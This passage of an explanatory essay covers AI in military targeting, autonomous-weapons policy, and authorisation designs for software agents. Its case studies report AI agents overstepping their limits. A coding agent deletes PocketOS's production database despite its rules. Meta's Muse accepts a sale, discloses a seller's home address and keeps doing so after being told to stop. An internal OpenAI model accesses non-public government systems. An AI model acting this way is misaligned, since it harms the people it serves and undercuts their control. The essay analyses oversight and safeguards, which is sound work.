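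#### Was AI at fault?

The first reports mostly blamed people. Klare notes that in March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime". Albergotti's unnamed sources agreed, saying the compound had probably come from a list that people had compiled over decades and that the military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets rather than fixed ones. Klare, however, describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision.

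Bloomberg later attributed a larger role to AI. According to the summary in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that others were responsible for the data and for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing pointed to a failure of its software. The company has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for signs that should disqualify it.

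These accounts can be reconciled. The false entry came from people's failure to keep the database current, not from Maven. But if staff took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that a person or the software had checked the entry, that was automation bias. According to Palantir, checking entries was never the software's function. The entry may well have gone unchecked because the staff relied on Maven to check it and Palantir relied on the staff.

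None of this is established. Accounts of the causes come only from anonymous officials and journalists' reconstructions, and nothing published so far shows that an AI system selected the school or that the strike would not have happened without one.

Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take "all feasible precautions", a duty under the laws of war. This duty favours restraint because it requires an attacker to check its intelligence before striking if it can.

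The US investigation began in March 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials were saying by mid-October that the report had been all but complete for several months, but the defence secretary's advisers meant to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said that the investigation was still under way. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of its completion, but the 30 days cannot start while the investigation is officially unfinished. 72news.ru, relaying The Atlantic, reported on 22 November that the Pentagon had still not said what caused the strike.

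### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow the people using them "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires rigorous testing.

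The directive leaves "appropriate" undefined, and there's a reasonable case for doing so. A ship's crew relying on a Phalanx gun can't deliberate about each shot. A rule requiring as much deliberation as planners can give a building over a week would leave the ship defenceless. Other governments use phrases such as "meaningful human control", which are no more precise.

The directive's use of *allow* is a bigger problem than its use of *appropriate*, because a weapon can allow judgement without anyone exercising it. For example, an approval screen may allow a commander to spend an hour on a target when the schedule leaves only a minute. Critics argue that the directive requires judgement but provides no mechanism to protect it when the system proposes targets faster than people can review them. If $n$ reviewers each need $t$ minutes per target, they can review $60n/t$ targets an hour. Once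 software proposes more than that, commanders must delay some targets, find more reviewers or reduce $t$. The directive does not specify which, and in a war the easiest option is to spend less time on each target.

For planned strikes, the speed of the software is a fairly weak reason to skip fresh verification. The United States struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, about 340 a day. Spending half an hour verifying each one would take 170 hours of work a day, or 21 or 22 people on eight-hour shifts. Planners would also need recent images and people trained to read them, and Shanahan says that he could barely fill targeting jobs as early as 2017. A military can solve these staffing problems before a war if it makes them a priority. Speed is a stronger reason to forgo human review for weapons such as the Phalanx, where no number of extra reviewers would help.

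The directive also has a gap that matters for Minab, because it excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. Maven helps to choose and plan strikes but does not fire anything, so the directive's central requirement probably doesn't apply to it. Even among weapons, some can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, as Just Security points out. A change of policy could therefore remove the person from the decision without any change to the weapon.

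Such a change may be coming. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He also asked how the new version would guard against the risks of AI-generated targeting recommendations, which would bring systems like Maven into the discussion.

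Congress has tried to add some of the missing safeguards. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* lists the requirements in a Senate bill: human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, fail-safe manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The records would help investigators after a strike like the one in Minab. The listed requirements do not include a minimum review time or fresh evidence about a target. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* similarly criticizes the bill for not detailing what human judgement would look like.

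### May a supplier refuse a lawful use?

Since late 2024, Maven has included the AI company Anthropic's language model Claude, which scans and summarises documents, among other tasks. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred it from military work, and OpenAI and others took over its role.

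The Pentagon argues that the right to decide belongs to the government rather than its suppliers. Congress and the courts set limits on what the military may do, and commanders answer to an elected government, while Anthropic's executives are unelected. If each supplier could add its own prohibitions, the rules for an operation would depend on whose software a unit used. A commander might also discover during a battle that a company considered the operation prohibited. Pentagon officials said that they did not want to carry out illegal surveillance or remove people from decisions about force, so they saw no need for a private company to forbid either.

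Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that current models are not reliable enough to run weapons without a person involved, and that surveillance law does not yet account for what AI can do with data the government can already buy. A manufacturer is usually in a good position to make the first claim, because it concerns the reliability of its own product. It can refuse to certify that product for a military use without claiming authority over military decisions.

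The comparison works for a refusal to sell but not for switching off a system already in use, when soldiers may be depending on it. NSPM-11 directs agencies to write contracts that prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* notes that this applies even if the company has safety concerns about how the military is using its model. The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with its policy. A supplier may still decline terms it dislikes, but it risks losing the government as a customer.

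The Pentagon has a better claim than Anthropic to decide which lawful operations to carry out, but that doesn't entitle it to any product on any terms. Punishing a company for stating a limit before signing may discourage others from admitting what their systems can't do. Neither side's terms would have protected the school in Minab, because Anthropic's ban covered weapons that act without a person, and people reviewed that target at every stage.

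## Software agents: working access and permission to act

A software agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop, so that it can choose and carry out a series of actions instead of only answering questions. On 24 April 2026, one such agent used a working login to delete PocketOS's main database in nine seconds. Nobody reviewed the deletion beforehand, whereas several people reviewed the target at Minab before the strike and all missed the error.

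### A token for web domains

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records, and it stored its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes a routine job that a coding agent was doing in the company's staging environment, the copy of the system that developers use for tests. The agent, from Cursor and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which held the live data.

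The agent used an API token, a string of characters that Railway's servers accept in place of a password. Crane had created this one to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the deletion of production data, the live records that customers depend on. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the hosting company's own account, Abdelwahab writes that Railway's servers authenticated the request and carried it out like any other. The agent had technical permission to delete the data but no authorisation, and no step in the process checked whether anyone at PocketOS wanted the deletion.

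The next morning, a Saturday, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of the newest firms were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, puts the outage at 30 hours, but Crane uses that figure for how long he had waited to hear whether recovery was possible. Railway later recovered all the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

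The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive commands on code repositories unless the user asked for them. When Crane questioned the agent afterwards, it replied that it had violated its rules and had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging copy. Crane concluded that written instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing", since the model can process them and still send the command. This conclusion doesn't depend on the agent's explanation, and a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence of what caused it.

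### "Allow Always"

Five months later, a Toronto technology reviewer named Matt Robb let Meta's agent Muse handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed to sell a keyboard to a buyer called Usman, settled the price, sent him Robb's home address and arranged an evening pickup. Usman arrived at about 9.15 pm. At 9.27 he received an automatic reply from Robb's account that read "Yep I'm here!" He gave up at 9.38 and later left Robb a negative rating. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* takes these times from screenshots that Robb posted. Mint reports that Muse accepted an offer of $600, but that figure is doubtful because one of the screenshots shows the keyboard listed at CA$15.

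During setup, Muse offered Robb "Allow One Time" or "Allow Always" for his Marketplace messages. He chose "Allow Always", expecting that Muse would still check with him before it accepted an offer, as Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) recounts from the Guardian's reporting. The Czech technology site SMARTmania explains in *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* that the permission covered automatic messages based on a template, which contained the pickup address he had typed in. According to SiliconANGLE, Muse compares each action with its existing policies and asks the user only if none of them authorises it. "Allow Always" had created a policy that matched every later message, so Muse never asked him.

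The setting was a standing rule for a channel, Marketplace messages. A message there might confirm that a keyboard is still available, accept a price, disclose an address or claim that the seller is at home, and each of these is a different decision. Someone could happily let an agent confirm availability without having thought about the other three.

Meta said its review found no breach of the privacy settings, and Robb says the company promised to make the prompt clearer. He accepts that he pressed the button but says he misunderstood how much it covered. Two of his other complaints don't depend on how the setting is read. According to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Muse suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set for another item, which Meta acknowledged as an error. Robb also says that when he told Muse to stop giving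 out his address and asked friends to test it, it gave the address to five people. His later instruction should have overridden the earlier setting.

Agents from AI laboratories also acted outside their assigned tasks in 2026. According to Mint, OpenAI disclosed in September that an internal model researching public statistics had accessed non-public parts of an Australian government service without permission.

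### From the ceiling to the record

Software can't tell whether Robb should invite a stranger to his home at night, but it can prevent an agent with the access to send the invitation from doing so without his decision. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a design that does this with a ceiling, a policy decision, an enforcement point and a record.

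The ceiling is the most the agent may ever do. The principal, meaning the person or organisation the agent acts for, sets it. For example, Robb might let Muse answer questions and negotiate down to CA$80, but not give final acceptance or share his address. The agent must not be able to raise the ceiling, because then the ceiling would not limit what it does.

Each time the agent proposes an action, a separate program compares the proposal with the ceiling and current conditions, and returns a verdict such as allow, ask or refuse. It needs to be separate because agents read text written by strangers. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes information that may influence a decision from a source entitled to grant authority. If Usman writes "send me the address", his message shows what he wants, but it doesn't give Muse permission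 to send the address. Instructions in a web page or shared document have no more authority than Usman's message.

A verdict has to be enforced by a component that can stop the action. This enforcement point belongs where the effect occurs, such as the server that sends the message or deletes the volume. Zhou and Zhang connect this to the established security principle of complete mediation, which requires a check on every protected operation. Railway's controls fell short of that. Before the incident, Railway held deletions made in its dashboard for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but carried out deletions requested by a program immediately. It now delays both. A delay is a weaker safeguard than asking first, because someone has to notice the mistake in time, but it suits deletions well. It would not have helped Robb, because Usman would still have known the address.

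The record shows what the agent proposed, which rule applied, who approved the action and what happened. Robb found out what "Allow Always" had covered by going through the logs with Meta's staff. The logs could show which option he had chosen, but not what he thought it meant.

One task may need several decisions about permission. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an assistant prepares a report from approved records and delivers it to a named recipient. It needs permission to read the records, to pass them to an outside processing service if it uses one, to share the draft with a reviewing agent and to release the final version. Permission to read a document need not include permission to send it. Similarly, Muse had a legitimate reason to hold Robb's address for the listing, but that did not settle whether it could give the address to buyers.

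### Narrow credentials, exact approvals and expiry

*Least privilege* is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task needs. If $N$ is the set of operations that a task needs and $P$ is the set that its credential allows, then the excess is

$$P \setminus N,$$

the operations in $P$ that are not in $N$, and least privilege keeps this as small as possible. For the PocketOS token, $N$ contained two operations, adding a domain and removing one. $P$ contained everything an account holder could do through Railway's interface.

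Companies have long given employees broader access than they need. According to Shajari, this is usually tolerable because professional judgement, supervision and the prospect of losing their jobs restrain people who could technically do a great deal of damage. An agent doesn't inherently have any of these restraints, so a credential that was safe enough to give an employee may be unsafe to give an agent.

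Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have had a narrower token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, or to one project and environment, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane seems to have a point about operations, because apart from a scheme for third-party apps, none of the tokens Abdelwahab lists is restricted to a type of operation, such as managing domains. If PocketOS's domains and database belonged to the same project, a token for that project might have deleted the database just as easily.

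$N$ is also hard to write down in advance for an agent, because the agent chooses the plan. The report-writing assistant could process the records locally or use the outside service, and only the second plan requires permission to disclose them. Some systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey select permissions to cover whatever plan the agent proposes. This keeps the credential from allowing more than the plan needs, but it doesn't show that the plan is good. For example, if an agent planned to fix a credential problem by deleting a volume, such a system would grant it permission to delete volumes.

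Approvals can be narrow too. Here is how Robb's setting compares with an approval for one exact action, using invented terms for the sale.

| | "Allow Always" | Approval of one exact action |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Any Marketplace message | Accept an offer |
| Item | Anything he lists | The keyboard |
| Price | Not specified | CA$80 |
| Buyer | Anyone | Usman |
| Pickup | Address in the template | A named café |
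| Expires | When he turns it off | 6 pm today |
| Uses | Unlimited | One |

In one design that Zhou and Zhang describe, the user approves a standard description of a single operation. A custodian program holds the credentials, checks the approval and carries out the operation only if it matches the description. If the agent changes the price or the buyer, it needs a new approval. Another system identifies the target before authorising an action, and checks again at the moment of use that the action will reach the same target. A check like this might have helped PocketOS, where the agent, by its own account, had meant to delete something that existed only in staging.

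Limiting an approval to one use guards against repeats, such as an agent paying twice because the confirmation of the first payment was lost. A time limit only partly guards against changed circumstances. Shajari cites an example from the security organisation OWASP in which an agent obtains approval for a purchase, someone lowers the user's spending limit, and the agent completes the purchase on the old approval. If approvals last an hour and the spending limit falls after ten minutes, the old approval remains usable for another fifty.

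Requiring exact approval for every message would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and people would soon get tired and approve messages without reading them. Exact approval makes more sense for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. Standing rules can cover the rest if they sort actions by effect. For example, Muse's rules could have been "allow" for questions about the keyboard, "ask" for accepting a price and "never" for sharing the home address.

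### An order approved under version 41

Shajari's proposal, Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA), addresses approvals that become outdated before they are used. It distinguishes capability, feasibility and authority. For a program that trades shares, capability might be the skill and tools to choose and submit an order, and feasibility might be whether the exchange can accept that order now. Authority is what the program may currently do under the principal's ceiling and policy. When the exchange closes, an order becomes infeasible, but the program's authority need not change. The program can also lose the authority to place an order that the exchange would still accept.

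ACCA makes authority depend on evidence that the program can be trusted with it. Suppose a firm has tested its trading program in calm markets and, because of those tests, allows it to place orders of up to $100,000 without asking. In ACCA, a piece of evidence $e$ counts at time $t$ only if

$$\text{Valid}(e,t) \;\land\; \text{Applicable}(e, X_t),$$

where $X_t$ describes the program and its circumstances at that time. If prices begin to swing violently, the test results are still genuine, so they remain valid, but they no longer apply. The firm's policy might set a limit of $20,000 for orders without applicable evidence. The program's authority would then shrink even though nobody had altered the program or the policy. It could grow again once markets calmed, but never beyond the principal's ceiling.

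The system gives the current state of authority a version number, which goes up by one whenever that authority changes, whether it shrinks or grows. In Shajari's example, the system authorises an order under version 41 and puts it in a queue. Before a worker program submits the order, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit, and the version becomes 42. A worker that treated queued orders as already approved would send it anyway. Under ACCA, the enforcement point rejects the order because 41 is no longer the current version. If the firm allows another attempt, the order must go through full authorisation again under version 42.

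With the limits above, an $80,000 order would fail on the second attempt. A $15,000 order would pass, but the enforcement point would have rejected it the first time because it compares version numbers and ignores the amount. Some harmless orders must therefore go through authorisation twice, and in a fast market the delay could cost money.

A change may also affect only one order and not the program's general authority, for example when a manager withdraws approval for that order. ACCA has an optional second version number for such cases.

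None of this works if the system doesn't detect the change. If it receives no data on volatility, the version stays at 41 and the order goes out. The check and the submission must also be a single step, because authority could otherwise change between them. Shajari relies on established techniques for this, such as a conditional write, in which a database makes a change only if the version still matches the expected one. Without something similar where the action takes effect, the system can use the version number to detect a stale approval but can't guarantee that the action stops.

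Shajari tested ACCA only in a simulated trading setting, where a local gateway rejected stale orders before they reached a simulated broker. The tests did not cover the stronger single-step guarantees. Shajari states that the tests don't show that ACCA works in other fields or prevents social or ethical harm. ACCA also does not set the ceiling on an agent's authority, so if Crane had declared that the agent could do whatever the token allowed, deleting the database would have been within its authority under every version of ACCA.

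### Conditions that no score can offset

A policy decision can be current and properly enforced and still be a bad one, and one way this happens is through a weighted average. Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, gives the example of an online platform whose AI system proposes to disable a user's account. A common method is to give each signal $x_i$ a value from 0 to 1, multiply it by a weight $w_i$ and act if the total reaches a threshold $\theta$:

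$$S(a) = \sum_i w_i\, x_i(a) \ \ge\ \theta.$$

Suppose five signals each have a weight of 0.2 and the threshold for disabling an account is 0.7. Automated flags score 0.9, resemblance to known abuse 0.9, the model's confidence 0.95 and past suspicious activity 0.8. The fifth signal, verified context, scores 0 because nobody has checked whether a hijacked device or a coordinated campaign of false reports caused the flags. The weighted total is 0.71, so the platform disables the account.

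Lavi's Right-to-Act proposal, from April 2026, replaces the sum with a list of required conditions $C_1, \dots, C_n$, each of which either holds (1) or fails (0). The decision rule is

$$D(a) = \text{ALLOW} \iff C_i(a) = 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The conditions might concern sufficient context, justification, proportionality, reversibility or authority. If the context condition fails, high confidence in the others cannot compensate. The result is "non-action", which may mean waiting, requesting more information or passing the case to a person. Lavi treats this as a legitimate result rather than a system error.

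Lavi also offers a proof that weighted scores are not equivalent to required conditions. It sets one required condition to zero and raises the other signals until the total passes the threshold. This assumes that the other signals can reach the threshold alone, and some scores are built so that they can't. If context had a weight of 0.4 and the other four signals 0.15 each, those four could contribute at most 0.6, too little to reach the threshold, so a zero for context would always block the suspension. Lavi answers that such a score is in effect a hard constraint. That seems right, but it makes the theorem nearly true by definition. The useful advice is to leave out of the sum any condition that nobody would trade away.

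Many other conditions are flexible. Robb might accept CA$5 below his minimum from a buyer who could come at noon, and a rule that treated his minimum as absolute would lose him the sale.

Long lists of required conditions also block acceptable actions by mistake. If there are ten conditions, and each wrongly fails for 5 per cent of acceptable actions, independently of the others, only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 per cent, of acceptable actions would pass all ten. Failing to act can also cause harm. If the suspect account is sending fraudulent messages, more people may lose money while the case waits for a reviewer.

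### Can a rule contain the judgement?

Lavi describes legitimacy as a "feasibility condition" and defines the permitted actions as a feasible set,

$$F = \{\,a : C_i(a) = 1 \ \text{ for every } i\,\}.$$

This has the same form as the set of plans that the utility's software searched before proposing to disconnect 4,000 homes. Once someone writes an ethical requirement as a condition for a program to evaluate, the result is another automated finding. The duty manager's screen would show "legitimate" where it used to show "feasible". That could be worse, because the manager may assume that someone has already considered whether the homes should be disconnected.

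Lavi's paper leaves the choice of conditions to each field. Its account-suspension case is a thought experiment in which the context condition fails by stipulation, but on a real platform a person or a system has to determine whether it fails. Suppose the platform proposes 1,000 suspensions, 100 of them against innocent users, and its context check catches 70 of those. The other 30 innocent users will lose their accounts with every required condition recorded as met. The rule prevents strong signals from outweighing a condition scored 0, but it doesn't protect users when a condition is wrongly scored 1.

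Shajari concedes that encoding a requirement does not guarantee protection if the system cannot reliably observe or enforce it, and that many social and ethical requirements are of this kind. A developer could add a condition that Muse must not cause anyone distress, but nothing in the Marketplace data would directly measure the distress of a man waiting outside with his wife and daughter. The program would have to measure something else, such as complaints, which arrive after the harm, or rude language, which a check would not have found in "Yep I'm here!"

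Ethical rules can still have a place in code. Software can often check whether a message contains the seller's address, whether a volume belongs to a live service or whether a payment exceeds a limit. People can make the ethical judgement when they write a rule based on such facts, and the software can then apply the rule consistently. A ban on sending the seller's address would sometimes be wrong, as when a shopkeeper sells from public premises, but the shopkeeper could find the rule and change it.

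Where software can't observe what matters, the condition can refer to a person's decision. An enforcement point can't check whether a deletion is proportionate, but it can look up whether Crane approved the deletion of this volume within the last hour. If the approval is missing, it blocks the deletion, however confident the agent is. This leaves Crane to judge whether the deletion is proportionate, but the condition would also be met if he had approved the request half asleep or left his approvals to an automated reviewer.

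## Who should hold the decision

Before an enforcement point can block a deletion until Crane approves it, someone has to decide that Crane should be the approver. Approval could instead have come from Railway, a second program, or the rental firms whose bookings were at stake. Economists studied a version of this problem long before software could propose actions, because the owners of a large company also depend on proposals from people who know more than they do.

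### Four steps of a decision

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) divide a decision into four steps: initiation (drawing up proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation (carrying them out), and monitoring (measuring how well the people involved performed and rewarding them accordingly). They call initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control".

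"Separation of Ownership and Control" (Fama and Jensen, 1983) mainly argues that when the people who manage an organisation's decisions don't bear most of the financial consequences, the organisation survives by giving decision control to someone else. A manager who wants a grand new headquarters will enjoy the office and pay almost none of the bill. If the same manager also approved the building and later assessed whether it had been worth the money, the shareholders would have little protection. Auditors apply the same principle to more junior staff, where an employee who sends out bills should not also receive or record the payments.

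Separation has drawbacks, and Fama and Jensen don't recommend it everywhere. When one or two people own a small firm and have the relevant knowledge, it is efficient for them to do all four steps, because they bear the losses from their own mistakes.

A software agent does not bear the consequences of its decisions. At PocketOS, an agent planned the deletion of a volume and carried it out without anyone approving the plan. Monitoring the result was left to rental firms with customers at the counter. The economic argument for a separate approver is mainly about people who favour their own interests, and there is no sign that the agent gained anything from the deletion. But a separate approver can also catch an honest mistake, as long as the approver has some source of information besides the proposal.

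Monitoring can fail in a less obvious way when it judges results against the system's own proposals. NaviHealth had a physician ratify each denial, but it measured case managers by how closely patients' stays matched the program's projections. That measure could show that staff had departed from a projection, but not that the projection was wrong.

Fama and Jensen's theory is about protecting owners' money. People under a flight path or at the end of a power line have even less influence over the manager than shareholders do, so the case for separate control seems stronger for them, although Fama and Jensen don't make that argument.

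### The right to decide and control over what is decided

Someone with the power to ratify decisions may not control them. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. In their model, a principal with formal authority hires someone to investigate possible projects and propose one. The principal learns what the projects would yield with probability $E$, and the proposer does with probability $e$.

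An informed principal picks the project she likes best, whatever the proposer has recommended. If only the proposer is informed, she approves his proposal, and if neither is informed, nothing happens. When the two chances are independent, the proposer has real authority with probability

$$(1 - E)\,e.$$

If a system always has a proposal ($e = 1$) and a reviewer examines one case in ten ($E = 0.1$), the result is 0.9. Out of 1,000 proposals, the reviewer decides 100 and the system in effect decides 900, though her name is on every approval.

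She need not be lazy or overawed by the machine. In the model, approving an unexamined proposal is her best choice, because she expects it to do her more good than doing nothing. She also has less reason to check when the proposer is well informed. Let $B$ be the value to her of the best project and $\alpha$ the fraction of that value she can expect from the proposer's favourite. Aghion and Tirole show that she increases her checking until

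$$(1 - \alpha e)\,B = g'(E),$$

where $g'(E)$ is the cost of a little more checking. The left side is what she gains by being informed. For a simple illustration, let $g'(E) = cE$, with $B/c = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.8$. If an employee is informed half the time, the principal sets $E$ at 0.3, and the employee has real authority in 35 per cent of cases. Replace him with a system that is always informed and she lowers $E$ to 0.1. The proposer's share rises to 90 per cent.

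Urgency and workload have the same effect. Aghion and Tirole find that principals are more likely to rubber-stamp when a decision can't wait, and that those with too many subordinates endorse many poor projects. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raises the question of how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. If a proper check takes ten minutes, a reviewer can do 48 in an eight-hour day. With 480 proposals a day, $E$ can't exceed 0.1, however conscientious she is.

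#### What the 90 per cent depends on

Being "informed" here requires knowing what every option would yield, and a reviewer who spends ten minutes on a case may learn only some of that. If she reads only the system's own summary, her $E$ is close to zero even if she reads every word. The reviewers at Minab examined the target, but they appear to have relied on the same false database entry. The model also overstates what the system knows, because setting $e = 1$ assumes that it knows the consequences of what it proposes. Real software can propose something every time and be wrong about many of its proposals.

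The most important assumption is that an uninformed principal prefers the proposal to nothing. This describes an air strike poorly, though it may be reasonable for a manager choosing between two adequate suppliers. Aghion and Tirole note that if some projects would harm the principal, she can withhold approval until the proposer gives her verifiable evidence that rules those projects out. A reviewer who refused everything she had not examined would stop 900 of the 1,000 proposals. She would then control what goes ahead, but the service might be useless, and the system would still determine which proposals she saw.

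One of the economists' reasons for delegating doesn't apply to software. A subordinate whose boss keeps overruling him stops looking for good projects, so a company can benefit from a boss who is too busy to interfere. Overruling a program doesn't reduce its effort, but a reviewer may make less effort when the program is usually right. Athey, Bryan and Gans model this trade-off in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. An organisation that wants a person to keep learning about the options is more likely to give that person the authority, and may even invest less in making the AI reliable. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) warns that people may "fall asleep at the wheel". Leaving a system less reliable to keep its supervisor attentive may benefit an organisation financially, but it would be hard to justify to anyone the system injured.

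### When the organisation chart is wrong

Real authority can also move before anyone makes a proposal. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system which selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire it while managers keep the final signature. He adds that the company selling the AI model has already limited what the system will recommend. Let $p_0$ be the model's default probabilities of recommending each option in situation $x$, and $p$ the probabilities after a customer has supplied its own instructions. The recommendations the customer can obtain are

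$$F(x) = \{\,p : D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_0) \le \kappa(x)\,\}.$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and $\kappa$ is the largest departure that the vendor's training permits. Moving a model to even odds requires a $\kappa$ of at least 0.51 if it favours an option 90 per cent of the time, and 1.61, about three times as much, if it favours the option 99 per cent of the time. Park tested models on 20 two-option scenarios and found that one with public weights became much less able to change its recommendation after its maker had trained it in values such as safety and honesty. For commercial models he could observe only the rigidity. A manager who rephrases a question three times and gets the same advice might take that as confirmation, when it may only reflect this rigidity.

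To find out who really decides in an organisation, Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but they warn that subordinates don't propose what they expect the boss to reject. The same is true of software tuned on reviewers' past approvals. A refusal rate of 1 per cent may mean that the proposals are good, that the system has learned the reviewers' preferences, or that nobody is checking. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) proposes scoring the gap between documented and practised authority by comparing decision logs with the official rules, mapping informal influence and questioning staff. Shariff, an independent researcher, says the method has not been validated.

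According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), approval is substantive only when the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, request further checks, and override the recommendation or refer it to someone more senior. Otherwise, the approver may take the blame for outcomes she couldn't control.

### Rival claims to one decision

Someone had to decide whether Frances Walter's insurer would stop paying for her nursing home on the 17th day. There are several plausible candidates.

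A physician is the obvious choice for those who think a person should decide every consequential action. A physician at the bedside can notice something that no form has a field for, and can refuse for that reason alone. Walter could also ask the physician for an explanation and complain to a licensing board if it was a bad one. This argument is serious because no list of constraints is ever complete. The difficulty is that each action gets less attention as an organisation calls more actions consequential, which follows from the arithmetic of $E$.

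Others would rather have people write the rules and let machines apply them. People can write a coverage rule in public and without hurry, before they know whose care is at stake. Software will then treat a patient with a persistent, well-connected son the same as a patient with no visitors. Discretion allows both mercy and favouritism. But a bad rule applied consistently is wrong for everyone in the same position, as happened with Robodebt. Someone also has to hold the power to change the rule, and *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* treats that change as a further action that needs its own decider.

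Perhaps the decision should go to whoever makes fewer mistakes. Suppose physicians wrongly end care in 5 per cent of cases and an automated reviewer does so in 2 per cent. Over 10,000 decisions that is 500 people against 200, so anyone who insists on the physicians has to justify 300 more people wrongly losing care. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting an AI's authority continuously through Bayesian learning, which means revising an estimate of its reliability as results arrive. In the simplest textbook version, a system that starts with no record and gets 97 of its first 100 cases right has an estimated reliability of $98/102$, or about 96 per cent. This method requires results that show whether a decision was right, and discharge dates can't show that when staff have targets for matching the prediction. Establishing how often people and automated reviewers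 actually err requires experiments.

The nurse who helped Walter to the bathroom had what Fama and Jensen call specific information, detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on to anyone else. A form with a box for mobility captures very little of it. This is why individuals or small teams make most decisions about their own cases in law, accounting and medical partnerships. But the partners also share liability for one another's work, so they don't need a separate approval for every case. A nurse doesn't share in the insurer's losses, and her employer may earn more the longer a patient stays. Her knowledge gives her a strong claim to judge whether Walter can dress herself, but a weaker claim to decide who should pay.

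Walter stood to lose the most, and she knew how much pain she could live with. Risking someone's recovery without her agreement to save somebody else money is hard to defend. Shareholders have a similar claim under company law. They leave nearly everything to a board but generally keep a vote on mergers and new stock issues. Aghion and Tirole also conclude that organisations tend to delegate decisions that matter little to the principal and a great deal to the other party, such as how an employee dresses.

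Consent is most convincing as a power to refuse something that others want to do to you. That power doesn't oblige an insurer to pay indefinitely, and it works badly for large groups. If the utility needed consent from all 4,000 households, and each was independently 99.9 per cent likely to agree, the chance that they would all agree would be under 2 per cent.

Finally, some ways of making the decision might be forbidden to everyone, as in Medicare's rule against ending care because of a prediction alone. A ban takes the choice away from people facing targets and deadlines, including decent people who would be relieved not to have to argue about it. For similar reasons, Aghion and Tirole think contracts or the law should protect employees from having to carry out orders to cover up a scandal or pollute a river. But bans can also block acceptable decisions. Park points out that safety and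 flexibility draw on the same allowance $\kappa$, so tightening it to block harmful recommendations also blocks some legitimate ones.

Many of these claims are compatible, because they concern different steps. Software can initiate a discharge, public criteria can limit it, a clinician who has examined the patient can ratify it, and the patient can contest it. The conflicts are over ratification, when two parties both want to make the final decision.

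### Accuracy and legitimacy

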